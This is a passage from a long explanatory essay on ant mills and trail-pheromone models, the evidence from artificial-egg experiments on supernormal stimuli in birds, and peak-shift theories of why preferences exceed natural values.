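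That result depends heavily on the constants. If the exponent were 1, an ant would still have a 0.955 probability of staying on the trail at each fork, but fewer than 1 ant in 100 would stay on it for 100 forks. AntSpace uses a constant of 24 where the 1989 model uses 5. If its exponent is also 2, an ant choosing between two sides would need 480 units of pheromone on the marked side, instead of 100, to follow the trail as reliably. Only returning ants can build a trail that strong, because they add pheromone until the level reaches 540, while outbound ants stop at 51. A circle of only outbound ants should therefore lose its members much faster in AntSpace than a circle of returning ants.

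The formula explains why ants stay on a trail, but not how the trail closes. An outbound ant in AntSpace chooses among the three squares ahead of it, so it cannot curve back onto its own path.

### The strength of a closed trail

Suppose that *f* ants pass a point each second, each leaves *q* units of pheromone there, and a fraction *r* of what is on the ground evaporates each second. The strength *C* of the trail then changes by *fq* − *rC* per second. It stops changing when the two terms are equal, which gives

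*C* = *fq* / *r*

or traffic times deposit per ant, divided by the evaporation rate. Edelstein-Keshet (1994), in *Simple models for trail-following behaviour*, uses the same kind of balance for the length of trail behind a single ant, which is its walking speed divided by the rate at which the trail decays. For the fire ant *Solenopsis saevissima*, Bossert and Wilson had put this length at roughly 28 centimetres.

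A lone fire ant could therefore find its own track again only on a circle less than 28 centimetres in circumference. Ants walking in file can maintain a longer circle if each reaches the scent of the ant ahead before it fades, so a larger circle needs a larger group. If an army ant's trail faded at the same rate as a fire ant's, about 1,300 evenly spaced ants could maintain a circle the size of Beebe's 370-metre mill. Army ant trails may fade faster or more slowly, which would change that number.

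On an open trail, *f* depends on how many ants keep choosing the trail. Ants that find nothing at the far end spread out, or go back and take another branch. If 80 per cent of the traffic returned to the trail after each round trip, only about 11 per cent would be left after ten trips. The trail would weaken as traffic fell, and by the choice formula, a smaller share of the ants would then take it at the next fork. The same process lets ants choose between two routes of different lengths. According to *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, the longer route becomes less attractive as more workers go to the stronger scent of the shorter one.

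Ants on a closed trail pass the same points on every lap, so the traffic stays constant until some of them leave, stop or slow down. If *n* ants walk at speed *v* round a loop of length *D*, the traffic at any point is *nv* / *D*, and the strength of the trail is *nvq* / (*Dr*). Neither quantity depends on food, so a loop does not lose traffic for being unproductive, the way a raid trail does.

Slowing down can weaken the loop, depending on how the ants mark the trail. If each ant leaves a fixed amount of pheromone per centimetre, a slower column makes a weaker trail because ants pass each point less often. If each ant leaves a fixed amount per second, a slower ant leaves more on each centimetre, which makes up for the less frequent passes.

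Speed also matters because the 1989 model has ants advance more readily where the scent is strong. In a field test of that model, Franks and colleagues (1991) used circular mills to measure how running speed varies with pheromone strength. A mill suits this measurement because the same ants pass the observer repeatedly. If ants run faster on stronger trails and lay scent in proportion to the distance they travel, a loop has a second positive feedback, because stronger scent makes the ants run faster and so lay scent at a higher rate.

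### How a circle starts and settles on one direction

Sanford Porter, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, gives the simplest account of how a mill begins. Each ant follows the scent of the one ahead, so if the leader loops round and starts to follow another ant in the group, the file closes into a circle. HuffPost's *Ant Mill Makes Swarming Creatures Commit Mass Suicide (VIDEO)* gives his explanation alongside film of a few dozen *Labidus praedator* in a mill. A file is likely to close this way only when the group has lost touch with the colony, because no ant stays at the front of a raid for long.

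Computer models suggest that ants need no special rule to form a circle. In *Pattern Formation and Functionality in Swarm Models*, simulated ants without memory laid and followed scent, and in every run the traffic settled into a loop. Most of these loops were nearly straight trails that closed only because an ant walking off one edge of the simulated ground reappeared at the opposite edge. The result shows that closed trails outlast open ones, but it greatly exaggerates how often they would form on a forest floor.

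*A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (2015) describes a model in which ants can form true circles. Ants looking for food follow the scent left by ants looking for the nest, and vice versa. In some arrangements, the two groups end up following each other in a loop. A mill can form this way only if the ants use two pheromones, and it isn't clear that army ants use them like this.

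Couzin and Franks simulated 50 ants on a closed loop of trail half a metre long, with the ants initially facing either way. An ant that came too close to another turned away from it. By chance, one direction soon had a few more ants than the other. Ants going against the majority had more head-on encounters and so turned round more often, which made the majority larger. This is also positive feedback, but it works through contact rather than scent. The ants settled on a common direction only when they turned aside at a moderate rate. Ants that turned slowly caused jams, while those that turned fast changed direction too readily to settle on one.

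Couzin and Franks fixed the scent in advance on a trail that was already closed, so their model explains how the ants come to agree on a direction, but not how the circle arises or how long it lasts. The biologist Frédéric Delsuc goes further than the simulation does when he credits this work, in the opening of an essay that the New Statesman quotes, with showing that the mill itself results from self-organisation.

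On a real raid trail, ants travel in both directions. Couzin and Franks filmed 11 centimetres of a trail in Panama and analysed 113 encounters between outbound and returning ants. The outbound ants turned aside more sharply and mostly used the two edges of the trail, while the returning ants kept to the middle. When the researchers gave simulated ants a preferred direction and made the outbound ones turn more sharply, three similar lanes formed. Lanes reduce collisions and so speed up traffic in both directions.

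Nobody has reported stable two-way traffic in a mill. Army ants seem to have some sense of direction, because when experimenters turned them round on a raid trail, they soon resumed their former heading, whether or not they touched other ants. If this sense worked like a compass, an ant in a mill would be going the wrong way for half of every lap, which should help break the mill up. Perhaps the ant tracks only which way it was moving along the trail, or perhaps the traffic overrides its preference. Turning single ants round in a sparse mill could help decide between these explanations.

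### What lets the ants out

The most obvious way for a mill to break up is for an ant to wander off and others to follow it. Under the choice formula, an ant on a loop with 100 units leaves it at about one fork in 440. If a few strays have left 5 units on a side path, fewer than 1 in 100 of the ants that later reach that fork will take the side path while the loop still has 100 units, but nearly a third will if the loop has faded to 10. A few strays can therefore empty a fading mill, though they would make almost no difference to a busy one. Beebe's mill emptied in this way, but only once the column had thinned to a single line.

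Edelstein-Keshet reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that ants lose a trail at a rate that falls exponentially as its traffic grows. In one example, a follower stays on a trail with moderate traffic 55 times longer than on a trail with none. Under some conditions, the model has two stable states, one with most ants exploring and one with most ants on strong trails. If mills behave like this, a circle might lose ants slowly for a long time and then break up quickly, because each ant that leaves makes the others more likely to leave. However, Edelstein-Keshet assumed the exponential rule for simplicity and did not measure it.

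Ants may also stray from a trail that is very strong. Laboratory studies of several species have found that ants follow a trail furthest when the pheromone concentration is intermediate. Couzin and Franks reproduced this in their model, where too much pheromone saturates the antennae, so that an ant in the middle of the trail can't tell which side is stronger. In the model of Deneubourg and colleagues, ants just become more likely to follow a trail as pheromone builds up. The difference matters in a mill only if the loop becomes strong enough to saturate the ants' antennae.

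Rain can both start a mill and end one. Couzin and Franks write that mills form in the field during exceptionally severe rainstorms, when a moderate number of ants become separated from the colony in a confined space. Rain also removes scent. If it washed away nine-tenths of a 100-unit trail, an ant would keep to the trail with probability 0.9 at each fork, so only about a third of the ants would still be on it after ten forks. Those that strayed would still be near the remaining trail and could find it again. Beebe's column closed up after an hour of heavy rain.

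An obstacle such as a fallen leaf probably frees fewer ants, since it blocks the path but leaves the scent beyond it. Ants that spread out along the leaf's edge are likely to meet the trail again on the other side. A leaf should free more ants from a circle a few centimetres across, where it might cover most of the trail.

Contact with the main column is a better way out. Suppose the column has three times the loop's traffic, and so 300 units of scent to the loop's 100. Where the two trails meet, 300 ants arrive along the column for every 100 that arrive along the loop. By the choice formula, about 89 of the 100 loop ants would join the column, while about 32 of the 300 column ants would enter the loop. The loop would shrink, and as its scent weakened, the exchange would become even more unequal. Beebe's ants probably had no main column left to meet.

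Pharaoh's ants put a repellent "no entry" signal on the unrewarding branch of a fork. *The Bayesian superorganism* suggests that this could stop an attractive trail from becoming too strong through positive feedback. These ants are also thought to have a long-lasting attractive pheromone for the trail network and a short-lived one for current food sites. The repellent lasts more than twice as long as the short-lived attractant.

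Neither a fast-evaporating trail mark nor a repellent one would automatically free ants from a mill. Fast evaporation weakens the loop, but the ants renew it on every lap. A repellent would work only if something prompted an ant to lay it. Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches, but an ant on a loop never reaches the end of a branch, so it would need some other sign of failure, such as a long time without food.

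*A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* describes a cluster of circling ants that breaks up just before many of them find the food at almost the same time. In this model, milling delays the ants rather than killing them, but the simulated food never ran out and the ants had no colony to be separated from.

### What more straying would cost

If army ants strayed more, they would escape from mills sooner but also lose the raid trail more often. The table uses the same chance of straying for mills and raid trails, and assumes that an ant that leaves does not come back.

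| Chance of straying at each fork | Ants still on a raid trail after 100 forks | Average number of forks before an ant leaves a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.23% (the formula, at 100 units) | 80% | 440 |
| 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 5% | Under 1% | 20 |

Raising the chance from 0.23 to 1 per cent would free a trapped ant more than four times as fast, but it would cut the share of ants that reach the end of the raid trail by more than half. Colonies raid about once a day and seldom form mills, so the harm to raiding would probably outweigh the benefit.

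Real army ants stray very little. Ants of some species weave from side to side along a trail, which Couzin and Franks attribute to errors in sensing the scent, but certain army ants barely weave at all. The researchers think this accuracy helps ants that depend almost entirely on scent to stay with the swarm. In species that do not raid in swarms, errors may be useful because an ant that loses the trail sometimes finds new food.

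Song and colleagues tested a similar trade-off by simulating raids by 2,000 ants, which either travelled in a single column or each set off in a random direction. When each food patch was small, the scattered ants collected 29 to 63 per cent more food. When patches were rich, the column collected more, because scattered ants could not learn of a discovery until they returned home. Real army ants mostly attack the nests of other social insects, which are rich patches. The study compared the directions in which ants set out, not how often they lost a trail, so it supports concentrated raiding in general but not any particular rate of straying.

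The trade-off also depends on an ant straying equally often whatever has happened to it. Couzin and Franks measured a speed of about 13 centimetres a second from their films, at which an ant covers a 100-metre trail in about 13 minutes. An ant that has run for an hour without reaching the nest, prey or the front of the raid is therefore very probably in trouble. If ants began to stray more only after an hour, they would break up a mill while hardly disrupting ordinary raids. To do this, they would need some record of elapsed time or effort, much as a digger wasp would need a counter to leave her loop. Tiredness might have a similar but cruder effect, since slower marchers may weaken the trail, but by then many of them could be close to death.

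### Whether their history holds army ants to this design

Delsuc proposed in 2003 that army ants have not evolved a better rule, if one is possible, because their evolutionary history constrains them. He drew on work published that year by the entomologist Seán Brady on what biologists call the army ant syndrome, in which ants forage only in groups, move the colony often and have highly specialised wingless queens. Brady concluded that this combination arose once, around 100 million years ago, and that no descendant lineage had lost it. In Delsuc's view, mills are one of the drawbacks of a way of life that army ants inherited and cannot easily abandon.

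The single origin now looks unlikely. Borowiec compared 2,166 stretches of DNA from 155 species in the army ants' subfamily and concluded that the syndrome evolved at least twice, once in the Old World and once in the Americas. Some analyses of the full data set still grouped certain Old World army ants with the American ones, but analyses of the data least prone to bias consistently supported separate origins. Within each lineage, no known species has lost any part of the syndrome.

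The persistence Delsuc wanted to explain has two possible causes. Army ants may be unable to change because each part of the syndrome depends on the others. A colony with a wingless queen cannot found new colonies by air, and one that hunts in a mass soon has to move to fresh ground. Alternatively, army ants may be able to change but do better as they are. The syndrome's second origin slightly favours this explanation, since it shows that ants from a different lineage evolved the same way of life, presumably because it was advantageous. The first explanation remains possible, because a way of life can be advantageous to evolve and still be hard to abandon.

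A larger gap in the argument is that the syndrome does not include any particular rate of straying, or any rule about what to do after an hour on the same trail. Both could have changed many times while the queens stayed wingless and the colonies kept moving. To show that evolutionary history prevents an escape from mills, we would need evidence that the trail rule itself is hard to change, which the family tree cannot provide.

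Work on a relative of the army ants suggests that the trail rule may be older than mass raiding. Rockefeller University's *When ant colonies get bigger, new foraging behavior emerges* describes research by Daniel Kronauer, Vikram Chandra and Asaf Gal on the clonal raider ant, which hunts in smaller groups. As the researchers enlarged the colonies, the raids came to resemble the mass raids of army ants, though the individual ants had not changed. If the ancestors of army ants became mass raiders in the same way, they may have kept a rule that suited small groups and followed it in crowds large enough to sustain a long circle. Researchers could test this directly by comparing how readily small and large groups of raider ants form mills and how soon they leave them.

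## What the experiments with artificial eggs measured

An ant in a mill follows ordinary trail scent that happens to lead in a circle. Researchers who gave birds artificial eggs changed the cue itself, making eggs larger, greener or more boldly spotted than the birds' own. The experiments began in the 1930s, and most of them recorded only which of several eggs a bird went to first. That is narrower than the best-known claim about this work, that a bird will desert its clutch for a giant egg.

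### Plovers, oystercatchers and the giant egg

In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus reported that ringed plovers preferred white eggs with black spots to eggs coloured like their own, which have dark brown spots on a light brown background. Tinbergen described the finding in *The Study of Instinct* (1951), together with a test on oystercatchers. The oystercatchers could choose between an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's and one twice as long as a gull's. They chose the largest most of the time.

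A herring gull's egg is about 7 centimetres long, so the giant egg was about 14 centimetres long and nearly 10 wide. It had roughly fourteen times the volume of an oystercatcher's egg.

Later summaries usually leave out how many birds took part and how many choices each one made. Etcoff's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2017) gives no numbers for either species and credits the plover result to Tinbergen in the 1950s.

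A majority of choices can mean very little if the choices were few or not independent. If a bird picks among three eggs at random, one particular egg will get at least six choices out of ten about 8 per cent of the time. Sixty out of a hundred would be extremely unlikely by chance if the choices were independent. But a single oystercatcher that always walked to the same spot could produce a large majority for whatever egg lay there.

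Species also differ in how much they attend to their eggs. According to Noble and Lehrman's *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, Tinbergen concluded in 1936 that terns returning to the nest rely on the look of the eggs to find their place much more than herring gulls or ringed plovers do. The famous results therefore come partly from birds already known to rely less on how their eggs look, and a tern might have behaved differently.

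### The volleyball

In the strongest popular version, from Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball*, an oystercatcher abandons its own eggs to sit on a plaster egg the size of a volleyball. Isegoria's *Human beings are susceptible to supernormal stimuli, too* claims that bird parents in general ignore their eggs and try to incubate volleyballs decorated to look like eggs.

Other versions describe a goose retrieving a ball instead. In San Saba News' *Hill Country Naturalist*, a goose rolls a volleyball into her nest. A textbook page from Macmillan describes a goose retrieving a soccer ball, and adds that the ball triggers retrieval more strongly than a normal egg. None of these accounts gives the number of birds that did this.

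An oystercatcher might try to sit on a volleyball, as in the story, but its preference for a 14-centimetre egg is not evidence that it would. A volleyball is about 21 centimetres across and has about seven times the volume of the largest egg Tinbergen described.

The claim that the bird abandons its own eggs is a bigger exaggeration than the claim about the giant egg's size. An oystercatcher incubates for more than three weeks, but its choice of the largest of three eggs may last a few minutes, and it could return to its own eggs soon afterwards. To show that it had abandoned its clutch, an observer would have to see it leave its own eggs uncovered for hours or days while it sat on the giant one.

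### Retrieving, sitting and continuing to incubate

A bird may roll an egg into the nest, settle on it, or keep incubating it for days. Popular accounts of the experiments don't distinguish these three responses, but the same egg can trigger one and not another, because the bird uses different cues for each.

Tinbergen and Booy found in 1937 that herring gulls sat on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily, but threw red objects out of the nest. When given a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, a gull repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped and pecked at it. Tinbergen attributed the sitting to the egg's shape and the pecking to its colour. If the gull managed to sit down, it came to rest, because it could no longer see the egg and now responded to the feel of the egg beneath it.

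A gull that sat on the red egg had therefore not permanently accepted it, because it would see the colour again the next time it stood up.

A bird that is eager to incubate may also sit on nearly anything. Tinbergen warned that because a strongly motivated animal will respond to good and bad dummies alike, an experimenter may wrongly conclude that it cannot tell them apart. If a gull sits as readily on blue eggs as on white ones, both are good enough to incubate, but the gull may still prefer one colour when it has to choose which egg to take first.

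### How Baerends and Drent used size as a measuring scale

Offering two eggs at once can reveal such a preference, but Tinbergen distrusted the method. An animal often responds to whichever object it sees first, so a slight difference in position can decide the result. He usually preferred to present models one after another.

Gerard Baerends, who had tested digger wasps as a young man, found a way to let gulls choose between eggs while accounting for the eggs' positions. He and Rudolf Drent led a group at Groningen that studied herring gulls over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999). The group put two dummy eggs on the rim of a gull's nest and recorded which one the bird rolled in first. The gull could then roll in the other egg, so its first choice showed a preference but did not mean it had rejected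 the other.

A gull may favour one side of the nest regardless of what lies there. Baerends and Drent measured this bias by finding how much larger the dummy egg on the other side had to be for the gull to take it first.

Suppose the dummies come in a series of sizes, each step longer than the last by the same proportion. If *L* and *R* are the values of the left and right dummies in these steps, and *b* is the gull's bias towards the left, it takes the left one first whenever

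*L* + *b* > *R*

This example uses invented numbers. When two dummies differ only in size, the gull switches to the right one once it is about three steps larger, so *b* is about 3. The experimenter then replaces the left dummy with an unspeckled one of the same size, and the gull now switches when the speckled dummy on the right is only one step larger. Speckling therefore affects this gull's choice about as much as two steps in size.

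Swapping the dummies' sides provides a check. With the speckled dummy on the left, its speckles and the gull's bias towards that side both favour it, so the plain one should need to be about five steps larger before the gull chooses it. If the gull switches at three steps instead, its bias has probably changed between tests, or the value of speckling depends on size.

Expressing each feature's effect in steps of size also lets researchers compare features that have no common unit, such as a green background and a rounded end. This method works only if the gull always prefers the larger of two otherwise identical dummies, and by about the same amount for each step.

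The Groningen group chose each new pair based on the gull's previous choices. This requires fewer trials, because the experimenter can concentrate on pairs near the point where the gull switches, but it also gives the experimenter considerable freedom.

The group called this procedure "playing chess with the gulls" and reported its results in the monograph *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*. In his review, Delius (1984) found the monograph's case for the procedure persuasive, but complained that the group had not explained the rules of the game well enough for others to repeat it easily. He also complained that the published test records suggested a good deal of arbitrariness. He didn't think these problems discredited the work, since he trusted good ethologists more than standard methods.

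### What the herring gulls preferred

The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and the gulls were more likely to retrieve the larger ones. Delius also reports a weaker tendency to favour dummies of normal size. Baerends and Drent concluded from the gulls' behaviour that the biggest dummies frightened the birds.

The preference for larger eggs therefore continued up to twice the normal length, or eight times the volume, at least when the birds were not afraid. These were the largest models tested, so the tests cannot show where the preference would end. A volleyball is outside the tested range, since it is three times as long as a gull's egg and more than four times as wide.

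Fear also complicates the measuring scale. If a very large dummy both attracts and frightens a gull, an extra step in size adds less to the dummy's value to the gull near the top of the range than in the middle. A side preference that seems to equal four size steps among large dummies might equal only two among normal ones. Comparisons between dummies close to normal size should be less affected.

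The gulls' preferences for shape matched real eggs more closely. They slightly preferred normally proportioned dummies to ones that were too broad or too long for their size, unless the misshapen ones were large enough to make up for it. Cylinders and prisms were less attractive still, but the gulls would retrieve and incubate even these.

The gulls preferred green backgrounds, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. They chose green over brown even though brown was close to the most common colour of real eggs. Blue came fourth, although herring gulls occasionally lay bluish eggs. The gulls also preferred many small speckles to a few large ones, and dark speckles that contrasted strongly with a light background.

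When the researchers varied several features at once, each seemed to add its own amount to a dummy's attraction. In the invented example, if speckling adds two steps and a green background adds one, a green speckled dummy should be worth three steps more than a plain brown one. A gull might therefore still prefer an egg of a poor colour if it were big enough. Tinbergen had described the same principle in other animals as the "rule of heterogeneous summation". Male grayling butterflies, for example, responded more to a pale, gliding paper model if the experimenters either darkened it or made it flutter.

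Because the effects of the features add up, combining the best value of each should produce an egg that beats a real one. The group made a green dummy with dense, dark speckles and the proportions of a normal egg, but 1.5 times as long. Delius writes that it was "clearly supernormal" compared with real eggs.

The group's standard dummies were meant to imitate natural eggs, but they attracted gulls less than real eggs did. Delius thought that the monograph did not explain this properly. A dummy could beat the standard one and still be less attractive than a real egg, so the comparison with real eggs is essential. The winning green dummy did beat a real egg, but it differed from it in size, colour and speckling together, so the result does not show that size alone would have been enough.

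Gulls that had incubated an odd dummy later preferred to retrieve that kind, unless it went strongly against their usual preferences. This is good evidence that they sat on dummies long enough to learn their appearance. A gull's earlier tests could therefore influence its later ones, especially if the same dummies kept reappearing.

The monograph compared these preferences for big, green and spotted eggs with the gulls' responses in other situations and found that the preferences were largely specific to incubation.

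### Conflicting reports about colour

According to *Baerends' eggs*, an account from the University of Groningen's museum, Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, took them to a colony on the island of Terschelling, and found that the gulls cared mainly about shape and size and little about dots or colour. But Delius reports a clear order of preference for colour and a consistent effect of speckling.

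The museum may have simplified a finding that size had a much larger effect than colour over the range tested. If so, "size matters and colour doesn't" is a reasonable summary for visitors. But it is wrong if it means that colour had no effect, because colour is one of the features that made the green dummy supernormal.

The 1937 finding that gulls treat blue, yellow, black and white eggs alike is harder to dismiss because it came from an experiment. But that experiment tested which eggs gulls would sit on, whereas the Groningen ranking came mostly from egg retrieval, and a gull that will sit on either of two eggs may still roll one in before the other. In both studies, gulls responded poorly to red eggs.

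These results also suggest why sitting down and continuing to incubate need separate tests. In 1937, the red egg stopped affecting the gull once the bird was sitting on it, but in the Groningen work the worst colours made gulls break off incubation. Both can be true if a gull settles on a red egg, gets up later to turn its eggs or change places with its mate, and then sees the colour again. An experimenter who watched for only ten minutes would then record acceptance of an egg that might be outside the nest the next day.

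### Gull chicks and the coloured patch

Retellings often combine the egg experiments with Tinbergen's work on newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak to get food. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had shown two chicks a stuffed gull's head with the red patch and another with the patch painted yellow. They pecked 66 times at the first and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen thought this proved that the patch triggers pecking, but wanted tests with other colours to see whether it had to be red.

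In 1948, Tinbergen published a test in a Dutch magazine in which chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. This result did not fit the story that later became famous. According to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), Tinbergen decided that he had made a mistake by showing the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted his data to correct for this, but never repeated the experiment with equal numbers of showings.

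This kind of bias can easily reverse a ranking. In another invented example, suppose a chick pecks ten times at the red patch on its first showing and nine times at the black one, and each repeat of the same model draws 10 per cent fewer pecks than the showing before. If the experimenter shows the black patch once and the red patch four times, the red one gets 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3 pecks, an average of 8.6. Black ranks higher with 9, though the chick prefers red when both are new.

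Ten Cate's group made replicas of the original models and ran both versions of the experiment. When they showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, it was again not the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. They also confirmed that the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately when it was shown more often. The group concluded that Tinbergen's corrected data matched their results reasonably well.

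Tinbergen was right about the chicks and about what had gone wrong, but he had replaced an observed result with a calculated one, and many people who cite the experiment do not know this. In a news text reproduced by Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate said that Tinbergen's account changed only slightly from one paper to the next, but that "a lot of small steps make a big one". He added that some of the changes made the result look simpler and more clear-cut than it had been.

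Red is the natural colour, so a preference for red over black is not a supernormal response. The supernormal claim rests on a different test, in which chicks supposedly pecked more at a red knitting needle than at a real beak, as Etcoff puts it. The 2009 experiments compared patches of different colours on model heads, so they are not evidence for or against the claim about the needle.

In the replication, chicks became less interested in a model after seeing it repeatedly, whereas herring gulls came to prefer the dummy eggs they had incubated. Because repeated exposure changed the animals' responses in both cases, a preference test needs a record of every earlier presentation. Such records would be particularly useful for the Groningen experiments, in which earlier choices determined the next pair of eggs.

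### Which objects robins leave in the nest

Recent field tests have mostly examined whether a bird removes a strange object from its nest. Hauber, Winnicki and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of egg recognition*, used 3D-printed models to test how much an object's shape can differ from an egg's before American robins throw it out. Brown-headed cowbirds lay eggs in robins' nests, and the robins remove most of these eggs.

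All the models were robin blue. One set had the same length but narrowed in steps from 17.1 millimetres, the width of the egg-shaped control, to 3.1. Another set had the same overall length and width but increasingly large flat panels, which made the models more angular. In each trial, the researchers put one model in a nest and counted it as rejected if it was gone a day later. They ran 79 trials, with five to nine usable ones for each model.

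The robins rejected narrow models more often than wide ones. Flat panels had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only when the analysis included egg-shaped controls. The robins had rejected one in fifteen of these controls, but the controls came from the previous year and a different manufacturer. The comparison without them is safer, and it leaves the effect of flat panels uncertain.

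Hauber and colleagues had expected robins to reject angular eggs more readily than narrow ones, because real eggs vary in width but never have flat faces and sharp edges. They suggest that robins may instead be sensitive to width because it helps them tell cowbird eggs from their own, while nothing in their evolutionary history has made them attend to edges. An earlier experiment with barn swallows in China also found that rejection rose faster with narrowness than with angularity.

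Weight could also explain the result, because the narrowest models were the smallest and lightest, and so perhaps the easiest to carry off. The researchers point out that robins do not need a light object, since they remove at least 90 per cent of full-sized models painted like cowbird eggs. But weight may still have made a difference. The researchers propose adding lead to the narrow models, which would test this.

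Robins also rejected more models in later trials at the same nest, another sign that earlier presentations affect how they respond. None of their own eggs went missing, so the birds that threw out strange objects did not confuse those objects with their own eggs.

These results support the old finding that birds judge eggs by a few features and tolerate large errors in the rest. They provide little evidence about oversized eggs, because none of the models was bigger than a cowbird's egg. The experiments also measured whether robins accepted an egg for a day rather than which egg they chose first, and a robin may leave an object in the nest without finding it attractive.

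### How strong the evidence for oversized eggs is

The best evidence concerns egg retrieval in herring gulls, which tend to retrieve larger dummies first, up to twice the length of a normal egg. Baerends and Drent's group studied this for many seasons and measured the main source of bias. But the same group produced most of the data, and its procedure is hard to repeat from the published description. Delius suggested analysing the results with a modern scaling program, which estimates the value of each dummy from all the choices together. That could show how much the size effect varied between gulls and how much it depended on which dummies were paired.

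Oystercatchers also preferred larger eggs, and a preference found in two species is more convincing than one found in a single species. But without the number of birds or an allowance for position, the oystercatcher result adds only modest support. The ringed plovers' preference for black spots on white is evidence about contrast, not size.

These experiments did not test whether any bird would desert its own eggs for a giant one. An experimenter could leave a gull's clutch in its nest, place an oversized egg in a second nest beside it, and record for a day or more which nest the gull sat on. A control group would have a normal-sized dummy in the second nest, because some gulls might move for reasons unrelated to size. The experimenter would also have to swap the contents of the nests, in case the gull was attached to one location, and return the eggs before they chilled. If the gulls went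 back to their own clutch after a few minutes on the giant egg, the preference would be real but would do their own eggs very little harm.

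## Why a preference can exceed anything found in nature

The green dummy that herring gulls preferred to real eggs was 50% longer than any gull's egg. Natural selection cannot have favoured gulls for choosing such large eggs, because none existed. The preference must be a by-product of how gulls respond to the objects they do meet. Researchers have traced such by-products to how much harm different mistakes do, how animals learn to tell two things apart, and how sense organs register a stimulus.

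### When only one kind of mistake is costly

In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, Staddon (1975) explained these preferences as a result of one-sided selection. If a bird loses something by accepting objects that are too small, and objects that are too large never occur, selection sets a lower limit on what the bird accepts but no upper one.

Suppose some gulls in a colony retrieve anything longer than 5 centimetres, while others retrieve only objects between 5 and 9 centimetres long. A normal egg is about 7 centimetres long. As long as nothing longer than 9 centimetres lies near a nest, both kinds of gull retrieve the same objects and raise the same number of chicks. If an experimenter puts down a 14-centimetre dummy, only the first kind retrieves it.

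This explains why a gull might accept a giant egg, but not why it would prefer one. A gull that treated everything over 5 centimetres alike would have no preference. The gull's response must also increase with size within the natural range, perhaps because smaller objects are more likely to be pebbles. It must then keep increasing beyond that range. One-sided selection allows this, but the response could just as well level off or fall beyond the largest natural egg, and it could differ between populations by chance.

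### Two overlapping response curves

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed a mechanism in 1937 that does produce a preference. When an animal gets a reward for responding to one stimulus, it develops a tendency to respond to that stimulus and to similar ones, which is weaker for less similar stimuli. When it gets nothing for responding to another stimulus, it develops a tendency not to respond, which spreads to similar stimuli in the same way. Spence assumed that the animal's behaviour depends on the first tendency minus the second.

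Suppose an animal finds food under objects of size 50 but not under objects of size 40. Both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and their heights are 1 and 0.6. The net response to an object of size *x* is then

*R*(*x*) = exp[−(*x* − 50)² / 200] − 0.6 exp[−(*x* − 40)² / 200]

| Size | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
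| 50 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 53.5 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The animal responds most at about 53.5, a size that has never brought it food. The first curve peaks at size 50 and is nearly flat there, so a slightly larger object reduces the tendency to respond very little. The second curve is still falling steeply at that size, so the same increase removes much of the tendency not to respond. Psychologists call this peak shift, in which the strongest response moves from the rewarded stimulus to one farther from the unrewarded stimulus.

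Hanson published the classic demonstration of peak shift in 1959. His pigeons got food for pecking when a light had a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not when it had a second wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group. He then tested them with a range of colours. When the two training lights had been close in wavelength, the birds pecked most at wavelengths below 550, and the closer the two lights were, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only with the rewarded light showed no shift.

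The invented example behaves similarly. If the unrewarded size is 20, the peak is at 50.2, a shift an experimenter would hardly notice. The peak moves to 51.3 if the unrewarded size is 30, and to 53.9 if it is 45.

The sum also has a lowest point, near size 32, beyond the unrewarded size. This minimum is hard to observe because a pigeon that has stopped pecking cannot peck any less. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes how Guttman avoided this problem in 1965. He first rewarded pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nanometres, so that they pecked at all of them, and then taught them to distinguish 550 from 560. They pecked least at colours beyond the unrewarded one, as the model predicts.

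Spence's model explains the preference for giant eggs less well. In the example, an object of size 100, twice the rewarded size, draws practically no response. Widening the curves without changing their heights can't move the peak past 65. A peak at 100 would require extremely wide curves, with the unrewarded one more than 0.83 times as high as the rewarded one. Herring gulls favoured larger dummy eggs up to twice the normal length, so this simple kind of peak shift probably isn't the whole explanation.

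It is also unclear what the unrewarded stimulus would be for a nesting bird. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest the nest's surroundings. A ringed plover's brown-spotted egg lies on brownish sand or gravel, and the black-spotted white eggs that plovers preferred differ from the ground in the same ways as a real egg, but to a greater degree. They point out that nobody tested enough other eggs to confirm this, and predict that a plover should also choose a plain egg the colour of the ground over a dark egg with light spots. The surroundings explain preferences for size less well, unless the gull is learning to tell eggs from pebbles.

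### Finches and bumblebees that learned their preferences

The best evidence that peak shift affects natural behaviour comes from zebra finches, which learn what a mate looks like from their parents. A University of Maryland course summary describes an experiment that ten Cate and Verzijden published in 2006. They painted the parents' beaks with nail polish so that some young males grew up with an orange-beaked mother and a red-beaked father, and others with the colours reversed. As adults, the males met eight females with beaks of various colours, and the researchers measured how much the males sang to each one.

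The males sang more to females with their mother's beak colour than to those with their father's, and even more to females whose beaks exaggerated the mother's colour. An inborn liking for red cannot explain this, because the exaggeration they preferred depended on which parent had which colour. A liking for anything unusual cannot explain it either, because the males tended to sing less to females with an exaggerated version of the father's colour.

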